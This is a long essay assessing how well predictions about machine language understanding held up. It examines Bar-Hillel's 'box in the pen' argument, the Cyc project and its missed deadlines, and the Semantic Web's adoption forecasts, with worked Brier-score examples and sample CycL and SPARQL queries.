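# Expert predictions of 2005 to 2018 about how machines would come to understand language, and how they held up

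## The three routes, and how a prediction can be scored

Natural-language understanding is the part of artificial intelligence that tries to get computers to work out what people mean when they write or speak. Work on it goes back to the translation programs of the 1950s. Between about 2005 and 2018, researchers disagreed over what was still missing. Some thought people would have to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, some hoped large databases of linked facts would supply it, and others expected programs to learn what they needed from ordinary text. Many made predictions based on their view, occasionally naming a year. Enough time has passed to check those predictions, but doing so requires first deciding what counts as correct.

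### A box in a pen

The disagreement is much older than those predictions. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) told a story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and readers pick the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel, who had organised the first conference on machine translation, claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to pick the right meaning.

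Readers manage it because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but small enough to fit in a playpen. Neither the sentence nor a dictionary contains this information.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start research on machine translation, had argued that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word will settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true for an intelligent reader, who brings the missing knowledge along, but not for a machine. He offered another pair of sentences as an example, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby gets the first right and the second wrong.

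Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they could not simply give the machine the knowledge. He wrote that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and in 1960 he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

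### Three ways to supply the knowledge

The most direct answer is to write the encyclopedia anyway. People build an ontology, which is a formal list of kinds of things and relations, with general truths written as rules that a program can reason from. For John's box, the program would have a rule that a container is larger than its contents, plus typical sizes for toy boxes, writing pens and playpens. It would try both meanings of "pen", find that the writing tool breaks the rule, and keep the playpen. In *CYC* (1995), an article on the large rule-writing project of that name, Douglas Lenat took up the same ambiguity and argued that a few facts about boxes and pens turn the task "from impossible to trivial". Bar-Hillel had already objected to this route in a reply to the computer scientist John McCarthy's 1959 paper "Programs with common sense". He asked how a machine that held countless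 millions of facts would pick out the few that should serve as premises for the deduction at hand. *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reproduces the reply.

A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as links between named things, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Links are simpler than rules, so they are easier for people to supply. When a program meets an ambiguous word, it looks the word up in the graph. The survey *Machine Translation using Semantic Web Technologies* (2017) starts from Bar-Hillel's problem and proposes such a lookup for every word with more than one translation. The system would query stores such as DBpedia, which holds facts drawn from Wikipedia, or BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia, and choose the sense that best suits the topic. A link between playpens and children might well settle John's case,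 but for a reason unrelated to size, and the same link would mislead the program in a story about a child drawing with a pen.

In a 2017 column, *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough*, Lenat described asking Google how tall the President of the United States was when Donald Trump was born. Lenat could not find an answer in the results, although Google could supply Trump's birth date, the name of the President on that date, and Harry Truman's height when asked for each separately. By Lenat's count, Google had 70 billion stored facts and Cyc had 15 million rules and assertions, but Lenat said Cyc could answer vastly more questions because a program could combine its entries. Lenat was promoting Cyc, so the comparison is not neutral, but the example fairly illustrates that a system can store all the facts needed to answer a question and still fail to answer it if it cannot reason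 over them.

Learning from text makes use of the enormous amount people have already written. A language model, for instance, is a program trained to predict the next or a missing piece of text, and anything that improves its predictions is useful for it to learn, including facts about the world. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007), a thesis on choosing between the senses of a word, agrees with Bar-Hillel that supplying the knowledge by hand is impractical and proposes learning from large collections of text as the workable alternative.

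This route has its own problem, because people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that a house is bigger than its owner. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, inferred such facts from sentences that imply them. "Tyler entered his house", for example, implies that the house is bigger than Tyler. Their program worked out together how pairs of objects compare in size, weight, strength and two other respects, and what each action implies about the objects involved. If things that are entered are usually larger than whatever enters them, every sentence with "entered" in it is a clue about sizes, and sizes already worked out are clues about other verbs. Solving the two problems together gave better results. By the same logic, a program could learn from sentences about putting pens into boxes that such pens are smaller than boxes, a fact Bar-Hillel thought it would need an encyclopedia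 for.

The routes can mix. In machine reading, for example, a system learns from ordinary text by automatically extracting facts, which it stores in a knowledge base.

### Two meanings of "understanding"

Whether a program that translates "pen" correctly every time understands the word depends on what "understanding" means. In one sense, a system understands a language if it uses it properly, which can be tested with tasks such as translation and question answering. Alan Turing took this approach in 1950 when he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of behaviour. The other sense requires something underlying the behaviour. Chen (2023), in *Trust, understanding, and machine translation*, describes two versions of this requirement. In one, the system has to connect words to the things they refer to. In the other, it has to have the right internal representations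 of what the words mean.

Chen prefers the stronger meaning and concludes that Bar-Hillel's position still holds, because translation systems lack understanding however well they translate. Part of this argument is hard to dismiss, since tests are fallible and researchers tend to blame the test when a chatbot passes some version of Turing's. But people must be able to check a prediction, and Chen concedes that the methods for checking a system's inner workings are missing or incomplete. The verdicts here are therefore based on how well systems use language, with a note wherever the stronger meaning would change the verdict, as it does for Bar-Hillel.

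Part of Chen's argument is about use. Chen argues that a system given the rule that a container cannot be inside a writing pen will handle a pen refill wrongly, because a refill is a container and sits inside a pen. Anyone can test this on a program.

### Route claims, date claims and barrier claims

Forecasters usually made more than one claim at a time. One page of Lenat's 1995 article has three, all tied to the example of the box and the pen.

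A route claim is a prediction that a given method will, or will not, be the one that works. Lenat claimed that the only way forward was for people to write a million common-sense axioms by hand. A date claim is a prediction that an ability will exist by a stated year. Lenat recounted a plan in which these axioms would let programs gather further knowledge by reading and learning, beginning in the mid-1990s. A barrier claim is a prediction that a method cannot achieve an ability unless something else is added. Lenat wrote that statistics and word frequencies "do not resolve" questions such as which meaning of "pen" is intended.

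Claims about dates, barriers and routes are best scored separately, because a forecaster can easily be right about the barrier and wrong about the date. A date claim can be checked once the date arrives. Someone can disprove a barrier claim at any time by getting past the barrier, but no one can finally confirm it, only say that it has held so far. Route claims are the messiest to score, since the system that works in the end may borrow from several routes.

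### Putting numbers on a prediction

When a forecaster states probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of marking weather forecasters that would not tempt them to write down something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions the modern form is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

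where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible.

A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. One result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because things with a 70% chance fail to happen fairly often. Over ten such forecasts, of which seven come true, the average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who said 50% each time would average 0.25, and someone who said 100% each time would average 0.30, because each of the three misses scores a full point.

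This rule rewards honest forecasts. If the real chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q.

Brier's formula adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so its scale runs from 0 to 2. In his 1950 paper, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance every time, which matched how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, those scores would be 0.095 and 0.21.

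Bar-Hillel gave no probabilities, and neither did Lenat in 1995. We can still score predictions like theirs by estimating how likely the event was under each of two views and dividing the first estimate by the second. The result, called a likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the event should shift the odds between the two views. The numbers below are invented.

| Event | Chance if learning from text is enough | Chance if hand-written rules are necessary | Ratio |
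|---|---|---|---|
| A program trained only on text picks the right sense of "pen" and of most other words | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Programs still fail on some sentences that people find easy | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Machine translation improves | 95% | 95% | 1 |

The first event should surprise people who believe in hand-written rules. The second counts mildly in their favour. The third favours neither view, though people often cite events of that kind as vindication. If the events are independent given each view, the ratios multiply to 8. A reader who started at odds of 4 to 1 against learning from text should move to 2 to 1 in favour.

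The weakness is that somebody has to fill in the percentages afterwards, knowing how things turned out. The best protection is to base them on the forecaster's original wording. A forecaster who wrote "no imaginable program" gave success almost no chance, while one who wrote "will probably struggle" gave it a much larger one. Vague forecasters are never badly surprised, so they should get little credit when they are right.

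Each prediction then gets one of four verdicts. It held if events met its test or, for a barrier claim, if nobody had overcome the barrier by December 2026. It held in part if only one piece of a compound prediction came true, or if the ability arrived in a clearly narrower form than the forecaster described. It failed if events contradicted it. A date claim fails even if the ability arrived only a few years late. A prediction cannot be scored if its wording sets no test that it could have either passed or failed.

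### Why the choice of test can flip a verdict

A prediction's resolution criterion is the stated test for judging it true or false. Forecasters often leave it out or give two. The verdict on Bar-Hillel's claims, for example, depends heavily on which criterion is chosen.

The narrow claim, that no program could pick the right pen, seemed right for a long time. In *The Box is in the Pen*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) built 1,200 test items, each with a sentence that takes common sense to translate and two contrasting translations. Neural translation systems preferred the right translation 60.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Four years later, in *You, human*, Michael Farrell (2024) had GPT-4 translate Bar-Hillel's story into Italian, and it chose "penna", the writing tool. Google Translate and DeepL chose "recinto", an enclosure such as one for sheep. That passes if the pen only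 has to be big enough to hold the box, but not if it has to be what Bar-Hillel meant, a place where small children play, though Farrell points out that John might live on a farm.

By February 2026, the language model Claude gave a cleaner answer. In a blog post, The Universe of Discourse's *Language models imply world models* (2026), it read "pen" as a playpen or animal pen, explaining that a box would not fit inside a writing tool. The blogger suspected that the famous example was in Claude's training data, so he also tried "what suit was the king", which Claude sensibly took to be about playing cards. Two questions are weak evidence, but Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They tested 57 models on choosing the right dictionary sense of words in running English text. The best were right about 95% of the time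 on a corrected version of a family of tests on which published systems had scored between about 79% and 83% for years. Judged by use, the narrow claim therefore failed. The models chose from a supplied list of senses, but so did Bar-Hillel's imaginary program, which had only two.

In the same study, whether models chose word senses as well as experts depended on how finely the senses were divided. With coarse distinctions, a top model was within the range of agreement among professional lexicographers. With the fine distinctions of WordNet, a standard database of English word senses, it was significantly below the lexicographers on the hard items. The lexicographers agreed only moderately on those items, with an agreement score of 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

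Bar-Hillel's broader claim was about translation as a whole. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives two criteria for it. In one passage, he offers to produce sentences that would defeat any fully automatic program proposed in the near future, and adds that his argument shows such translation is unattainable "altogether". In another, he sets the standard as the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and insists that he is comparing only averages.

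Judged by the challenge to find sentences that defeat machine translation, he is still doing well in 2026. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects texts, images, audio and video that strong translation systems still get wrong. One example is a Latin line in which "never" can go with returning from war or with dying in it. Most models translated it into German as a safe return, which loses the ambiguity. Another is a very simple sentence in Sandawe, a language with little written material, which models refused to translate or made up a translation for. These are real failures, although the Sandawe one is about scarce data and has little to do with knowing the sizes of boxes. The collection can't show how machines compare with qualified translators on average, because its contributors picked the examples for being hard. That would require error rates for both on the same ordinary documents.

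He also said that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come "in the foreseeable future". He named no year, but the prediction held up on any ordinary reading of that phrase in 1960, whether ten years or even thirty.

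## Hand-built common sense: the Cyc project and its deadlines

In 1984, Douglas Lenat began building Cyc, which was very close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. The project started at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved in 1995 to Lenat's own company, Cycorp. It went much further than most attempts to write out common sense by hand, and Lenat repeatedly predicted when it would succeed.

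Lenat had spent the previous decade on programs that made discoveries by following rules of thumb. AM, his thesis project, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules, rediscovered prime numbers, and then got stuck on trivial arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules. It helped Lenat win a war-game tournament two years running (he credited the first win 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO), but eventually it stopped making discoveries too. Yuxi Liu's critical history *Cyc* (2025) traces the project to the lesson Lenat drew from these programs. He thought people rarely get stuck in the same way because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of everyday knowledge, so a program would need one too.

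### How Cyc works

Cyc consists of assertions, which are statements in a logical language called CycL, and programs that draw conclusions from them. Most of the general assertions are things nobody would bother to say. Lenat gave some examples in 1995: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. In a simplified version of CycL, a few assertions about Socrates look like this:

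```
(isa Socrates MaleHuman)
(genls MaleHuman Human)
(implies (isa ?X Human) (mortal ?X))
```

The first line puts Socrates in the collection of male humans. The second makes every male human a human, and the third is a rule in which ?X can stand for anything. Together they imply that Socrates is mortal.

To represent sentences like "John gave Mary a book", Cyc's builders treated the act of giving as an object of its own, so that they could attach John, Mary, the book, the date and the place to it in separate assertions. The more obvious choice, a relation called "give" with places for the giver, the receiver and the gift, would have left nowhere to put "last August" or "in the library". They also had to replace their original format, which listed properties under the name of each thing, because it was awkward for statements about what one country believes another country wanted.

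Nearly all assertions are true only by default. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Lenat's team at first gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. They dropped the numbers because people using such schemes are tempted to invent decimal places so that one rule narrowly beats another. Cyc now compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. Given only that Pingu is a bird, it concludes that Pingu can fly, and it withdraws that conclusion when someone adds that Pingu is a penguin.

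Each assertion also belongs to a context, or microtheory. "You cannot see anything" is true in the context of total darkness, and it does not contradict the assertion about noses, which assumes there is enough light. Vampires can exist in one microtheory and not in others. Microtheories let people add millions of statements without making them all consistent, but people must also decide where each new fact belongs. By 2010, according to sources that Liu collected, Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels deep, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to place a new fact.

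In 1985, Lenat and two colleagues used an example from John McCarthy to show how such knowledge would help with language: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, though neither sentence mentions it. If a program has already linked the sadness to the death, and has an assertion that Wellington was in England at the time, it could reason as follows.

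1. People react to an event only if they are conscious of it. Wellington reacted to Napoleon's death, so Wellington was conscious of it.
2. To be conscious of an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear of it. So Wellington outlived Napoleon, and either saw the death or heard about it.
3. Nobody can be in two places at once. Wellington was in England, so he did not see a death on St. Helena.
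4. Therefore he heard about it.

Other assertions explain why this is likely. News of famous people spreads widely, and their rivals take a particular interest in it. If Napoleon's barber had died that day instead, those assertions would not apply, and the program should not infer that Wellington probably knew. The program needs at least half a dozen pieces of knowledge to follow two short sentences, and someone must have entered all of them.

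The program also has to find them among millions of others, which is the problem Bar-Hillel had raised against McCarthy. CycL is so expressive that no program can be guaranteed to find every valid conclusion, so Lenat gave up on that guarantee and aimed for speed. His team answered Bar-Hillel's problem by hand-building many specialised inference engines, each fast on a narrow kind of question, such as whether something can belong to two categories at once. The engines post partial results in a shared workspace, where other engines can use them. Cyc had two specialised representations with their own engines in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The most general engine was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and Cycorp turned it off in 2010.

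### The knowledge pump

Lenat planned for people to enter only enough knowledge by hand to get Cyc started, which he called priming the pump. He thought the field was stuck because a program needs common sense to understand text, but can't pick up common sense by reading until it understands text. He wrote that learning "occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". Once it had that starting knowledge, Cyc would learn by reading and by talking to people, and after catching up with human knowledge it would run experiments of its own.

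Entering knowledge was supposed to get easier well before Cyc could read. The 1985 article describes "copy&edit", in which someone who wants to add a fact finds a similar one, copies it and changes the details. As Cyc grows, the nearest match gets closer. Cyc would then start to suggest the edits itself. For example, it might represent medicine as a kind of warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If it had a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within but no medical equivalent, it could propose one and make most of the substitutions.

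To their credit, Lenat and his colleagues attached numbers to this idea. In autumn 1985, each encyclopedia article they encoded required dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that this figure would settle at about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles. They also wrote that if they could not represent an example of each of about 400 types of article within a few years, it would be time to "rethink the entire project".

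They were much less clear about when the pump would count as primed. The original plan was for a million hand-written axioms. In 1991, a journalist reported a break-even point of about 10 million facts. In 2015, with 15 million assertions in Cyc, Lenat said the pump was 95% primed. Because the threshold keeps moving, a believer can always explain Cyc's failure to start reading by saying it needs more assertions.

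Liu has a different explanation, which I find more convincing than a shortage of assertions.

By about 2000, Cyc could turn CycL into stilted English, which only takes a vocabulary and some grammar. Turning English into CycL is far harder, because the program has to work out what "pen" means or what "they" refers to before it can write the assertion down. Liu argues that this takes as much common sense as translating the sentence into Japanese. If so, Cyc needed most of the common sense it was supposed to gain from reading before it could start to read.

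### The deadlines

Lenat's main forecasts for Cyc, in order, were these.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Encode a one-volume encyclopedia and most of the common sense behind it | About 1995 | Held in part |
| 1990 | Cyc has enough knowledge to start learning by reading | 1995 | Failed |
| 1995 | Cyc learns by reading and discovery within ten years | 2005 | Failed, if a stated hope counts as a forecast |
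| 2001 | Cyc has 100 million assertions, about as much as a typical person knows | 2007 | Failed |
| 2001 | Cyc has learned everything that humanity collectively knows | 2011 | Failed |
| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done | Already true | Cannot be scored |

The 1985 plan allowed about 150 person-years to encode an encyclopedia of roughly 30,000 articles, at a paragraph per person per day. By 1995, the team had spent about 100 person-years and entered a million assertions about 100,000 concepts. That was ten times as many concepts as the 10,000 entries they had expected to have once they had covered every type of article. But they had stopped trying to encode the encyclopedia because they had decided that the knowledge it left out, which every reader already has, mattered more than what it contained. This was a sensible change, and the 1985 article had allowed for replanning. The article had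 also predicted that, if all went well, Cyc would become a "knowledge utility" akin to an electric utility in the mid to late 1990s, but nothing like that happened.

The 1990 forecast came from a midterm report in which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that the project was on schedule. A year earlier they had looked forward to a time around 2000 when nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc on it. In 1995, Lenat wrote that Cyc was still "moving toward the transition point" at which it could support learning and language understanding.

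He also wrote that his hopes for both in the next ten years were "very high". Strictly, this is not a testable prediction, but Liu takes it as an expectation that Cyc would start learning on its own by about 2005, which fits the rest of the article. Lenat had some grounds for optimism. In 1994, he and Guha had reported that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*, and could work out the meaning of most of those if it had the proper names. But in 2006, Cycorp researchers described a system for turning English into CycL, and human reviewers judged only about half of its output correct. With that error rate, someone has to check everything the program learns from reading, and in 2023 people were still checking each general rule by hand before adding it to Cyc.

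The 2001 forecasts depended on volunteers. Cyc then had about 1.5 million assertions, and Lenat told journalists that the online public would add 10 million in 2002, and more quickly after that. Cycorp released a free subset called OpenCyc and offered it as a backbone for the Semantic Web, an effort to make web data usable by programs. In 2005 it also released a game in which players judged whether statements were true. The game never got past a test version, and Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017. Cyc had about 15 million assertions in 2015. At the growth rate Liu calculates, doubling every six years, it would reach 100 million in about 2032, 25 years later than forecast.

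Cyc missed all three of the deadlines that fell between 2005 and 2018, which were those for 2005, 2007 and 2011. Anyone assessing the project in 2005 could see that it had missed the 1995 deadline for learning by reading, and that Lenat had responded with new dates and larger promises. In a 2005 interview he was more cautious, saying it could easily take another two decades before countless software applications were built on a much larger Cyc. That prediction was too vague to score, though two decades have passed and it has not come true.

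The missed deadlines did not change Lenat's view of what was wrong with everyone else's work. *The Voice of the Turtle*, which he published in 2008 and based on a light-hearted talk from two years earlier, opens with complaints about the Turing test and then lists ten things that had held the field back. In Liu's summary, Lenat argued that learning programs have only a "veneer of intelligence" and stall once they use up the knowledge their makers have quietly put into them. One example was BACON, which rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion from data in a few hours of computing. It could do this because its creator had given it only the relevant measurements, which Kepler had taken ten years to identify.

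This is a good criticism of BACON, and of Lenat's own early programs. His remedy was still to give a program enough knowledge by hand that it could start learning on its own. But after 24 years, the same criticism applied to Cyc, since almost everything it could do came from knowledge that people had put in.

By 2016, Lenat was describing the priming as more or less complete. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported on Lucid, a new company formed to sell Cyc's abilities, a move Lenat partly attributed to "the doneness of Cyc". He said most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge in fields such as finance and oncology. He gave no test of doneness, so the statement can't be scored as worded. It was wrong by the standard of the original plan, in which a primed Cyc would go on to teach itself. In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive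 scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models, which they thought often understood English better than Cyc did.

Two claims on the box-and-pen page of Lenat's 1995 article have failed. His prediction for the mid-1990s did not come true, and models trained on text now choose between word senses well enough to refute his claim that statistical methods faced a barrier. The reason for thinking that hand-written axioms were the only way forward therefore no longer holds. Lenat was less dogmatic about this than his later reputation suggests. He wrote in the same article that he and his colleagues had known they had "little chance of success", that nobody knew how far users would get without something like Cyc, and that the question would "be settled empirically".

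### What the effort bought

By Liu's count, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The labour was about 13 times what the 1985 plan had allowed for the encyclopedia. Liu also estimates that the cost of adding an assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015. This could be a faint sign that the knowledge already in Cyc was making it easier to add more. It could equally mean that a client's written business rules are easier to encode than everyday knowledge about fruit and vegetables, or that the work got cheaper with practice, as it does in most industries.

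The best defence of Cyc is that people paid for it. According to Lenat, Cycorp was profitable from the start and never took on debt. In 2005, about half its revenue came from US government agencies, and its later customers included the bank Goldman Sachs. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). MIT Technology Review reported that the system should then return suitable patients, with the chain of reasoning behind each one.

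Lenat later said the Cleveland work had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in its knowledge base. If so, this is the strongest evidence that a general store of knowledge was worth building, because a system written only for heart surgery would have had to start from nothing. But the figure is Lenat's own, and outsiders have had little to check it against. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who both favour building knowledge into machines, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Liu found no results for it on public benchmarks.

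Some former employees have been more sceptical in online discussions. They wrote that much of what clients saw came from algorithms that programmers had written for the particular project, and that some clients might have done nearly as well with simpler database software. These recollections are anonymous and should not carry much weight, but they suggest a reason why sales are poor evidence for the knowledge pump. A company can support itself by selling well-built specialist systems even if the common sense underneath them contributes little.

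The chain of reasoning is useful in itself because a doctor who disagrees with an answer can look through the steps, find the assertion responsible and have someone correct it. However, the steps only show that the answer follows from the formal query. At Cleveland, users typed their requests in restricted wording, then picked from fragments that Cyc offered as possible interpretations. They therefore shared the work of understanding the English with Cyc.

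### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how suddenly AI might become powerful. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO, Lenat's earlier program, and thought Lenat had wasted the years since on Cyc. Hanson replied that people who think so highly of EURISKO should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this reasonable and was impressed by how much knowledge Cyc had brought together, though Yudkowsky thought most of it was bogus.

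Hanson also predicted that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's contents, even if they had to translate them into another format. They did not, and Liu found that researchers outside Cycorp made very little use of Cyc, even though free and research versions were available for years. Hanson's prediction was conditional, but he took the condition seriously, and today's language models contain a great deal of knowledge, none of which had to come from Cyc.

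In 2023, a LessWrong user writing as 1a3orn scored the whole debate point by point. 1a3orn judged that Yudkowsky had won on Cyc, while Hanson had won on the importance of computing power and on whether AI systems would be able to share what they had learned with one another. 1a3orn found the value of human-written content harder to judge. Some commenters disagreed with parts of the scoring.

The dispute about content is partly about what Hanson was defending. If he meant that a capable system needs a vast amount of knowledge that people have already worked out, language models support him, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Even Lenat's critics could accept that much. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, wholeheartedly agrees that AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world built in, and treats how to encode it as a separate question. If Hanson meant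 that people would have to prepare that knowledge for the machine, as Cyc's staff did, language models count heavily against him. Their developers collect and filter text, but they do not translate it into logic one assertion at a time.

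## The Semantic Web and knowledge graphs, 2001 to 2012

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, wanted everyone with a website to help write down what programs needed to know, work that Cycorp paid its own staff to do. In the *Scientific American* article *The Semantic Web*, Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001) proposed that web pages carry facts in a form that programs can use, alongside the text for human readers. They thought older knowledge systems became unmanageable as they grew, because everyone had to accept the same central definitions of words like "parent" and "vehicle".

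The article opens with Lucy, whose mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent, a program that carries out tasks for her, gets details of the treatment from the doctor's computer. It looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that her mother's insurance covers, then compares their free appointments with Lucy's calendar and her brother's. Berners-Lee and his co-authors wrote that this would not require the kind of artificial intelligence found in films, because the clinic's office manager would already have used ordinary software to label its web page.

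In "The Semantic Web" (2001), Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila predicted that machines would comprehend "semantic documents and data, not human speech and writings". Their plan avoided the problem of understanding language, since a program does not have to work out a fact from English if the writer has also stated it in a form the program can handle. Other people hoped for more from large databases of facts, and Google later promoted its Knowledge Graph as a step towards understanding what users mean.

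### Finding Ms. Cook

The basic unit of the Semantic Web is the triple, a fact with three parts, like the links in a knowledge graph. One of the article's examples shows how programs would combine them. You met a Ms. Cook at a conference and have forgotten her first name, but you remember that she works for one of your clients and that her son goes to your old university, Avondale. No single page says all this. Suppose that the client is a company called Brightwater (an invented name) and that three different websites carry one triple each:

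```
(WendyCook, worksFor, Brightwater)
(MikeCook, childOf, WendyCook)
(MikeCook, studiesAt, AvondaleUniversity)
```

In a simplified version of SPARQL, the standard query language for triples, the search would be:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person worksFor Brightwater .
  ?child childOf ?person .
  ?child studiesAt AvondaleUniversity .
}
```

As in Cyc's rules, a word with a question mark can stand for anything, as long as it stands for the same thing on every line. The first line matches everyone who works at Brightwater. The second keeps only those with a child on record, and the third only those whose child is at Avondale, which leaves Wendy Cook.

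This only works if the three websites use the same names for the same things. The article gives the example of a firm that hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The clowns' software copies the customers' addresses, which aren't marked as billing addresses, and many of the clowns are sent to post office boxes. To prevent this, every concept gets its own identifier, which looks like a web address, so that a program can tell a billing address from a street address even if people call both "address".

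Ontologies deal with the opposite problem, where two names have the same or closely related meanings. If one site had published (WendyCook, motherOf, MikeCook) instead of the second triple, the query would find nobody unless someone had also published a rule that if X is the mother of Y, then Y is a child of X. A program that followed a link to this rule could add the missing triple. Cyc made the same kind of inference, but on the Semantic Web anyone could publish rules. Berners-Lee and his co-authors accepted that this would lead to paradoxes and unanswerable questions.

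### Norvig's three objections

The plan depended on millions of people publishing accurate data. On 18 July 2006, Berners-Lee gave a keynote talk at AAAI, a conference of AI researchers in Boston, and Peter Norvig, a director at Google responsible for search, spoke first afterwards. According to the news report *Google exec challenges Berners-Lee* (2006), Norvig was not against the Semantic Web but saw three obstacles, "incompetence being the first". He said Google dealt with millions of site owners who could not write HTML, the basic code of web pages, so they would struggle with anything harder. The second obstacle was that market leaders would see no reason to share data in a standard form. The third was that people who already tricked search engines to sell Viagra would find it easier to lie when fewer humans were looking at the data.

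Nick Montfort was in the audience and wrote up the exchange the same day in *Google's Norvig Questions Berners-Lee on the Semantic Web* (Montfort, 2006). By his account, Berners-Lee said that people would not write triples by hand, because simple scripts could convert their existing databases. On competition, he said that booksellers had put their titles online, then their prices, then their stock levels, each time because a rival had done so. He agreed that deception was a problem. According to a copy of the news report that Shi (2006) sent to a mailing list, he replied that the Semantic Web would also record who had published a fact and why anyone should trust it.

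With the first reply, Berners-Lee backed away from what he and his co-authors had expected in 2001, that ordinary users would compose Semantic Web pages. In his slides for the talk, which the web standards body W3C published, he listed hand-annotated pages among the "myths" about the project and called them "too much trouble!"

Other critics doubted that people would ever agree on a vocabulary. *The Fate of the Semantic Web* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) summarises two of them. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in 2001 that there is always more than one way to describe something and that no scheme of categories is neutral. Clay Shirky argued in 2003 that most real-world data cannot be recombined by simple logic, and that the project needed more coordination than people would manage.

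Berners-Lee answered that nobody needed one big ontology. Many small groups would each agree on their own terms, a few large ones would agree on terms for everybody, and only the parts that someone used together would have to be consistent. His slides include a half-joking estimate of the time this would take. If a community of n people needs a committee of c = 1 + 3 log₁₀ n members, and agreement takes c² weeks, each person's share is c²/n weeks. A team of ten needs a committee of four and 16 weeks, or 1.6 weeks each. A planet of ten billion needs a committee of 31 and 961 weeks, over 18 years, but each person's share is practically nothing. Someone who belonged to one community of every size would contribute about 3.2 weeks in total. The estimate assumes that every committee eventually agrees, and it leaves out the work of getting people to use the result correctly.

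Even correctly linked data can disagree. In the talk *Semantic Web Adoption*, Herman (2007), the head of W3C's Semantic Web work, used Calgary to show how programs could move between two databases. DBpedia's entry for Calgary was linked to an entry in the geographical database GeoNames and marked as the same place, but DBpedia gave the population as 988,193 and GeoNames as 968,460. The figures may have come from different years or used different boundaries, but a program can't use the link to choose between them.

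Herman also described projects in which the design worked well. One W3C group had converted public databases of genes, proteins and medical articles into about 400 million triples. A single query across them searched for genes that are active in a type of brain cell damaged by Alzheimer's disease and that help cells pass on signals. According to the slides, many of the genes it returned were related to the disease. Biologists share a technical vocabulary and want each other's data, so Norvig's first two objections applied much less to their databases than to the open web.

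### Gartner's percentages

In May 2007, the technology research firm Gartner forecast how widely the Semantic Web would spread, and Herman quoted three of its predictions. Gartner expected that by 2012, 80% of public websites would use some "semantic hypertext", meaning labels inside ordinary pages, and 15% would use more extensive ontologies. It expected most web pages to carry labels of some kind by 2017.

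The Web Data Commons project has since counted labelled pages in Common Crawl, a large public sample of the web. Its results appear in Primpeli (2018, *WebDataCommons releases 38.7 billion quads Microdata, Embedded JSON-LD, RDFa and Microformat data*), Primpeli (2022) and Brinkmann (2025).

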